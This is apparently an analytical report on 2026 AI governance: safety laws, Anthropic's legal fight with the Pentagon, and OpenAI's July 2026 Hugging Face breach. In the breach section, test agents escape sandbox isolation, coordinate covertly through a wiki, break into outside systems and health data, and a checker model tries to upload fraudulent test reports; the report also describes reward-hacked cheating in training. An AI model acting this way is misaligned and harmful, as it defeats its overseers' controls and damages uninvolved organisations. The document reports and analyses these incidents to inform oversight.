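Compliance takes a smaller share of revenue at a company that has just raised $81 billion than at a start-up trying to catch up with it. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders and let others close the gap. Whether the law protected incumbents would depend on details such as which models had to wait and who paid for evaluators and audits.

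### What the law requires

Amodei's proposed legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can help build its successors, and a way to control the overall pace. To control the overall pace, he prefers a rule that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless their safeguards have improved to match. The rule resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, but every frontier developer would have to comply.

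Suppose such a law imposes a penalty worth 2 points in the payoff table on any company that races. A now does better by pausing if B pauses (4 instead of 3), but still does better by racing if B races (−4 instead of −5). Both companies will pause only if each trusts the other to do so, which makes outside verification valuable. With a penalty of 4 points, A does better by pausing whatever B does.

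Existing laws are weaker than this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

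Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise in the policy is not automatically part of the framework, so readers have to check which document contains a commitment before they treat it as legally binding.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has added a law on audits, which could let outsiders check whether a company follows its published framework.

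The European Union's rules come closest to a pause commitment. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic has, also agree to write and follow a safety framework and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that judgment, and it can fine a company that breaches the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

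### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If both companies in the payoff table signed a contract to pause, each would get 4 points instead of −2. But in the United States, rivals who agree to delay their products or limit their research risk breaking the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress. An AI company could try to show that its case is different because a short pause was necessary to prevent a specific danger, but the legal risk would be considerable.

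European competition law allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, if consumers get a fair share of those benefits. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. An agreement to delay a dangerous model would have a much better justification, but it would still restrict technical development.

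Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies can lawfully campaign together for a mandatory waiting period, and each can independently delay a model. Anthropic's promise to match rivals with strong safeguards also avoids a formal agreement, but those rivals cannot enforce it.

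## Anthropic and the Pentagon: safety limits against a government customer

The policy that ended Anthropic's promise to pause took effect on 24 February 2026. On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The limits protected third parties, namely Americans the government might watch and anyone a weapon might kill by mistake. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

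### From a contract to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always banned the two disputed uses, but they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They also allowed weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

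In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

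Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out future uses than about current plans. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it.

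Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

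The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon soon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here".

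Michael had made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo two days earlier. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, had sought an "approval role" in operations, and had become hostile in the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. According to RedState, press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

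### What Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives the company much less control.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse some requests | Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
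| Usage policy | Bans a longer list of uses | Bans fewer uses, but always included the two in dispute |

Safeguards built into a model can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A ban in a contract avoids these mistaken refusals, but someone has to detect when the customer violates it.

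Anthropic had no reliable way to find out whether the Pentagon had broken either of its two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it could not change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had it. If an officer used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would probably learn of it only through a leak or from a partner. It could then try to enforce the contract or withhold its next model. The limits therefore protected the public less than the argument over them might suggest.

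The same facts undermine Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, and the government later stopped relying on that claim. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. This is at least possible, because Anthropic trains each new model and the Pentagon relies on regular updates, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. These tests should catch a model that refuses many tasks, but could miss one that fails only in rare conditions. However, other AI suppliers could also poison their models, and Lin found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would.

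### Who should decide: the case of missile defence

The main argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Armed forces also have to know that their tools will work when they need them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business. But Thayer also argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

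Missile defence is a hard case for Anthropic's position. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, flying at 2 kilometres per second. It will arrive in 30 seconds. If an interceptor takes 12 seconds to reach it, the crew has 18 seconds to decide whether to fire. An officer might manage that for one missile. But if 20 missiles arrive together and each approval takes 5 seconds, approving all the launches takes 100 seconds, which is too long to save the ship.

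Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage limits. If Michael's account is accurate, though, the arrangement would have been useless on that ship. Any exception for missile defence would have to be written into the contract beforehand.

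The example also supports Anthropic's reliability argument. Suppose the system examines 100,000 objects a year, of which 20 are missiles. If it mistakes 0.1% of the harmless objects for missiles, it will fire at about 100 of them, and some may be airliners. A president's authority to use the system doesn't reduce that number. The developer also knows things about how its model fails that a customer may not.

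But this argument supports a limit only until the system becomes reliable enough. Amodei described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". If tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than the ship's existing defences, a continued ban would make the crew and passing airliners less safe. The Pentagon is also better placed to run those tests because it knows the conditions in which it would use the system. A contract could set a maximum error rate and let an independent tester decide whether the model meets it.

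Reliability matters less to the surveillance limit, because a model that watches people accurately may be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. Suppose the government can lawfully buy phone location records, and an analyst needs eight hours to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling a million people would take 4,000 analysts a full year, so the labor required protects most people's privacy. An AI system could remove that protection without anyone breaking the law, and an "all lawful uses" standard would then protect Americans only after Congress had changed the law.

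Elected legislators have a better claim than Anthropic to decide how much surveillance a country should allow, but that doesn't oblige the company to supply the tools before they have decided. According to the March court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The lawsuits concerned the further measures the government took.

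### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the two supply chain laws go to different places.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the exclusion under the second law, but sped up the case |
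| 27 August | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | Upheld the exclusion under the second law, by 2 to 1 |

In August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had called the company arrogant and "sanctimonious" in his announcement, and Michael's memo repeatedly mentioned Anthropic's public statements. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

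She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The appeals court held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

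Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly states its limits and keeps to them is not the kind of danger the law was written to address (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

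The majority's reading seems too broad, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a normal safety measure. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. A refusal alone is not enough to justify an exclusion, because the law requires the defense secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The strength of that safeguard depends on how willing courts are to examine the findings.

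Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that developers could not keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may use it, and contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*,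 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### The terms other developers faced

On 9 January Hegseth had told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. He told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns.

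OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor at a difficult time for Anthropic, so his judgment should be treated with some caution. Unlike a contract, a technical safeguard can work even when the supplier can't see how the customer uses the model. But it can also block legitimate requests, as the health agency found. Because the appeals court objected to restrictions that a company builds into its model, a safety layer might also expose OpenAI to the same designation as Anthropic if the Pentagon came to dislike it.

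Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt. Amodei also said that military decisions belonged to the government, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The two differed in that Anthropic insisted on ruling out two kinds of use in advance. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the permitted uses expand whenever the law allows more, and the developer has no contractual ground to object.

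Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Most of the threatened loss therefore came from the attempt to drive away other customers.

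Some of that damage occurred before Lin blocked the measures in March. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Other parts of the business did well. By the summer the government was arguing in court that Anthropic had suffered little harm, because its valuation had risen and it had kept its federal contracts. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the harm. Government agencies still wanted the company's technology. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

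Anthropic was also releasing stronger models, so none of this shows that the refusal itself attracted customers or investors. But when its shares began trading in November, investors valued the company at $2 trillion even though the Pentagon's exclusion was still in force, so they evidently thought it could prosper without the Pentagon's business.

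## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: when testing itself endangers others

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No customer had asked for this, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that carried out most of the breach. The people at risk were third parties, including Hugging Face, its users and many other organisations that OpenAI's agents turned out to have affected. Protecting them would have taken research time and some computing power from OpenAI.

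### What OpenAI knew before the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A prototype built for internal research drove the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, also took part. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment with no direct internet connection. It had checked the environment beforehand, but some of its staff had seen agents get around the isolation weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

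| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had seriously compromised an internal service | It took the service offline, closed the known holes and restarted the tests on 7 July |
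| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI | It began to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from both companies matched | It told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The advice of 27 June matters most, because the main break-in began two weeks later. The restart on 7 July is easier to understand. OpenAI had repaired the damage it knew about, and the leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents had been communicating or why this mattered. Another OpenAI team, however, had seen agents do this in May.

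Stopping the run would probably have caused OpenAI little disruption, because the prototype was not heading for release and so no launch depended on its results. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that on-call staff had to make a difficult judgement with little guidance.

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. It found out from OpenAI nine days after the main break-in began. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

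Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour much more closely than the company's decisions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. So the public has only OpenAI's account of why the test continued after 27 June, and the company's technical report records the advice but not the reasoning behind it.

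OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, apart from the cuts it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, it had kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for the analysis.

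### Which protections a realistic test can keep

A company has to measure a model's dangerous abilities before release to know which safeguards it needs. Refusals and filters can hide those abilities, so OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards for the test, but not all of them.

| Protection | Would it spoil the measurement? | State in July |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cyber requests | Yes | Off, on purpose |
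| Detailed instructions to stay within the task | Perhaps, if they also discourage legitimate attempts | OpenAI used simpler instructions than in its products |
| Automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning | No, if the monitor only watches and raises alarms | Not running on these tests |
| Isolation from the internet | No | In place, but agents got around it |
| A safe way to give up on an impossible task | No | Agents rarely gave up |

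Monitoring would have done the most good without distorting the results. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, but even a weaker monitor would have had a chance of alerting the team in time.

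The last row of the table concerns the design of the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent should be able to report that a task looks impossible without being pushed to try anything else, and OpenAI now trains its models to do this. Removing all 198 tasks would be a mistake, because some may be solvable, and a better model that solved them would reveal a new ability.

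The number of agents also matters. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose there are 20,000, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In this example, a hundredfold cut would lower the chance of harm to about 2%. That calculation assumes the agents are independent, which is optimistic because in July one agent's discovery helped the others.

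The trouble may have begun in training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had rewarded it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, similarly argued in an essay quoted in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* that a scoring program rewards cheating it fails to detect. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training caused trouble in much the same way, since OpenAI chose how to score the answers but didn't intend the result.

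Rules about release do little to prevent harm from testing, because a prototype may never reach a release decision and can still harm people outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies its risk process to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

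### The same problem at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three of OpenAI's rivals also had incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, some as early as April. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed something there. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Anthropic, Meta and Google all traced their incidents to test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

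Meta blamed Irregular, an outside firm that runs tests for it. Hiring a specialist makes sense, because few people know how to run such tests. But if several developers hire the same specialist, one wrong setting can expose all their models. The developer is still responsible for checking the setup, since it supplies the dangerous model and the victims have no contract with either company.

Government testers have had trouble too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

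A misconfigured test is the easier problem to fix, because one person can check for an internet connection before the test starts and a second can confirm the result. In July, OpenAI's agents worked around a barrier that was in place, so a checklist would not have been enough. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers who reviewed the breach think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

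### The Medicare portal and the duty to notify

Hugging Face discovered its own breach, but other victims depended on OpenAI to search its records and tell them. In the Medicare portal case, named after Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the country's national health data portal in June 2026. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public.

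The access came a month before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI began its broad review of its agents' activity only after the breach. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of affected organisations so far and was notifying others as it identified them. It later said it had notified more than 100 by 26 September. An organisation affected in June and notified on 26 September would have waited 88 to 117 days to hear from OpenAI.

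Other June incidents took a similar time to surface. In October OpenAI added four of them to its public list, which then had 19 entries. It had discovered three of the four only in August or September. In one, which OpenAI classed as critical, an internal model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site had refused its first request. Financiarul does not name the country, so it is unclear whether this is the Australian case.

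A late warning can do harm. Until a health agency knows about an intrusion, it can't check what is missing, fix the weakness or warn patients. It may also waste time looking for a criminal.

OpenAI has a partial excuse, because it had roughly 50 petabytes of data to search, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). But it may have known about one episode that it did not disclose at the time. In June, agents were using a German wiki as a message board, and moderators were deleting their pages. Fortune (2026) reported that this activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who found the episode took this as evidence that employees had noticed and shut the agents down.

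According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained that it had handled the Hugging Face breach through its normal process for security incidents, whereas the wiki activity looked like another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. This is close to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Once a company has written about a fault, the next occurrence seems less remarkable, even if it now affects outsiders such as the wiki's moderators, who had to clean up the pages.

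The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also had to investigate for itself. It found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and had sent millions of automated requests that may have contributed to an outage in May. Selena Deckelmann, its head of product and technology, said OpenAI had to accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring such risks, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

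A better rule would depend on what happened to the victim. A company should have to report an agent's actions to the system's owner if it would have to report an employee for doing the same thing. The first notice could be short, with the full explanation to follow. California and New York already set deadlines for reporting some safety incidents, but those reports go to the state rather than the victim. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident is also of little use if discovery takes three months.

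Privacy measures can prevent a company from notifying people whose data has leaked. OpenAI's agents also uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. OpenAI had removed the information linking the images to accounts, which protected users' privacy in training but left the company unable to tell them individually about the leak.

### The pauses and what they cost

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, tests, other research and product work continued.

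OpenAI also now requires monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. By contrast, on 27 June on-call staff advised that the test could go on.

The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

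OpenAI said the summer's work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay, a rival could have pulled ahead by about 15% during the two pauses combined. That is probably an overestimate, because much of OpenAI's research continued. Monitoring is a longer-lasting burden, because it uses computing power for as long as the models run. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing over safety concerns, according to Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026), and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which the next section covers.

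### Did safety take priority, or only after harm?

Some of OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that it was willing to put safety first. It had already cut off its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing unexpected failures, and it restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring. OpenAI described this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The August pause was partly a precaution, because OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. In September it stopped work on its best models over an incident that it said it had contained.

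OpenAI's conduct before the breach suggests the opposite. Staff saw agents reach the internet in May, advised in June that the test did not have to stop, and restarted testing in July two days after discovering a serious compromise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had monitors it could have used on the tests. It paused deployment training only after its agents had attacked another company, and began the wider pause only after another escape.

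The second reading fits the evidence better for the period up to July. A company that gave outsiders' safety strict priority would have paused the test on 27 June until it understood what the agents were doing. But the breach seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour, because in September it accepted a broad pause over a much smaller incident.

It is less clear whether the repairs are good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its product safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An automatic monitor is also of limited use if it can misbehave like the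 agents it watches. On 6 October, five days after training resumed, a model that OpenAI had assigned to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about test results.

### A safety case before training

One proposal would require developers to argue that a training run is safe before starting it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces such arguments, called safety cases, to safety-critical industries and treats them as arguments about deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes training. Under that approach, a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build, as well as to release.

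This is harder than a safety case for release, because the model doesn't exist yet and nobody can test it. Judging by what went wrong in July, the developer would have to show at least four things:

1. It has a reasonable estimate of how capable the model could become, based on earlier or smaller models, and will stop to test again at set points.
2. Outsiders would be safe even if the model tried to escape.
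3. Monitoring covers every run, including tests, and raises an alarm early enough for someone to act.
4. A named person can stop the run, and someone has explained every earlier warning.

The second claim depends heavily on whether the protections can fail together. Suppose an escaping agent has to get past a sandbox, a network barrier and a monitor, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million succeeds. If the same flaw defeats both the sandbox and the network barrier, one in 10,000 succeeds. Over 10,000 attempts, that shared flaw raises the chance of at least one escape from 1% to 63%. An assessor would want to know how strong each protection is and what the protections have in common.

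A safety case could still have failed in July. OpenAI had tested its environment and believed it worked, so the company could have written a persuasive argument on 7 July. Only the fourth requirement would have forced the company to combine what separate teams had seen in May and June, and then only if their reports had reached whoever wrote the case.

Much therefore depends on who judges it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Both can see confidential evidence but belong to the organisation that wants to train the model. An outside evaluator would be more independent if it had a right to the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. Companies can currently refuse all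 of this.

A regulator could demand that access and forbid a run if the case was weak, but it would need staff who understand frontier training, and most of those people work for the developers. It would also have to decide quickly, because delays would give companies a reason to describe a large run as several small ones.

The plaintiffs in two lawsuits reported in October want judges to step in sooner. LASST, an American nonprofit that campaigns for safe technology, wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing or running agents that can enter other people's systems without permission. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants an order barring OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside party approves their safety limits. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, and the court would have to find an assessor who knows enough to judge the limits and does not need to stay on good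 terms with the company.

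## Who can stop a release: OpenAI from the 2023 board to GPT-6.1 Astra

Courts and regulators rarely decide whether a company may release an AI model, so someone inside the company has to be able to block a release. In 2023 OpenAI relied on a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive at any time. OpenAI has since added an advisory group and a safety committee, and has made promises to two state attorneys general. These arrangements mainly protect the public, and using them can require OpenAI to delay or cancel a product.

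### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

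The board's dismissal of Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about it a minute before the public did, and soon offered Altman and his colleagues their own research team. By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Investors wanted Altman back, and a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion was in doubt. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

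The directors' motive is still disputed, so it would be wrong to treat the episode as a board trying to stop a dangerous product. Some press reports cited fears about safety, but Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, denied that a disagreement over safety was the cause. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A law firm hired to investigate found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI did not publish a full report.

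Whatever the motive, staff, investors and a partner undid a lawful decision. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman but no power to make employees stay or prevent Microsoft from hiring them. If nearly all of them had left, they could have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no say. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little to people who stood to lose money. A better explanation might still have failed, given how much money was involved.

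The power to hold back a single model may be easier to use. Staff lose much less from a month's delay than from their company's collapse, so they have less reason to revolt.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff test the model and report on its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive has chosen to decide.

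| Who | Part in a release | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and recommends | No |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Yes |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Monitor the conditions they set in 2025 | Only by asking a court to enforce those conditions |

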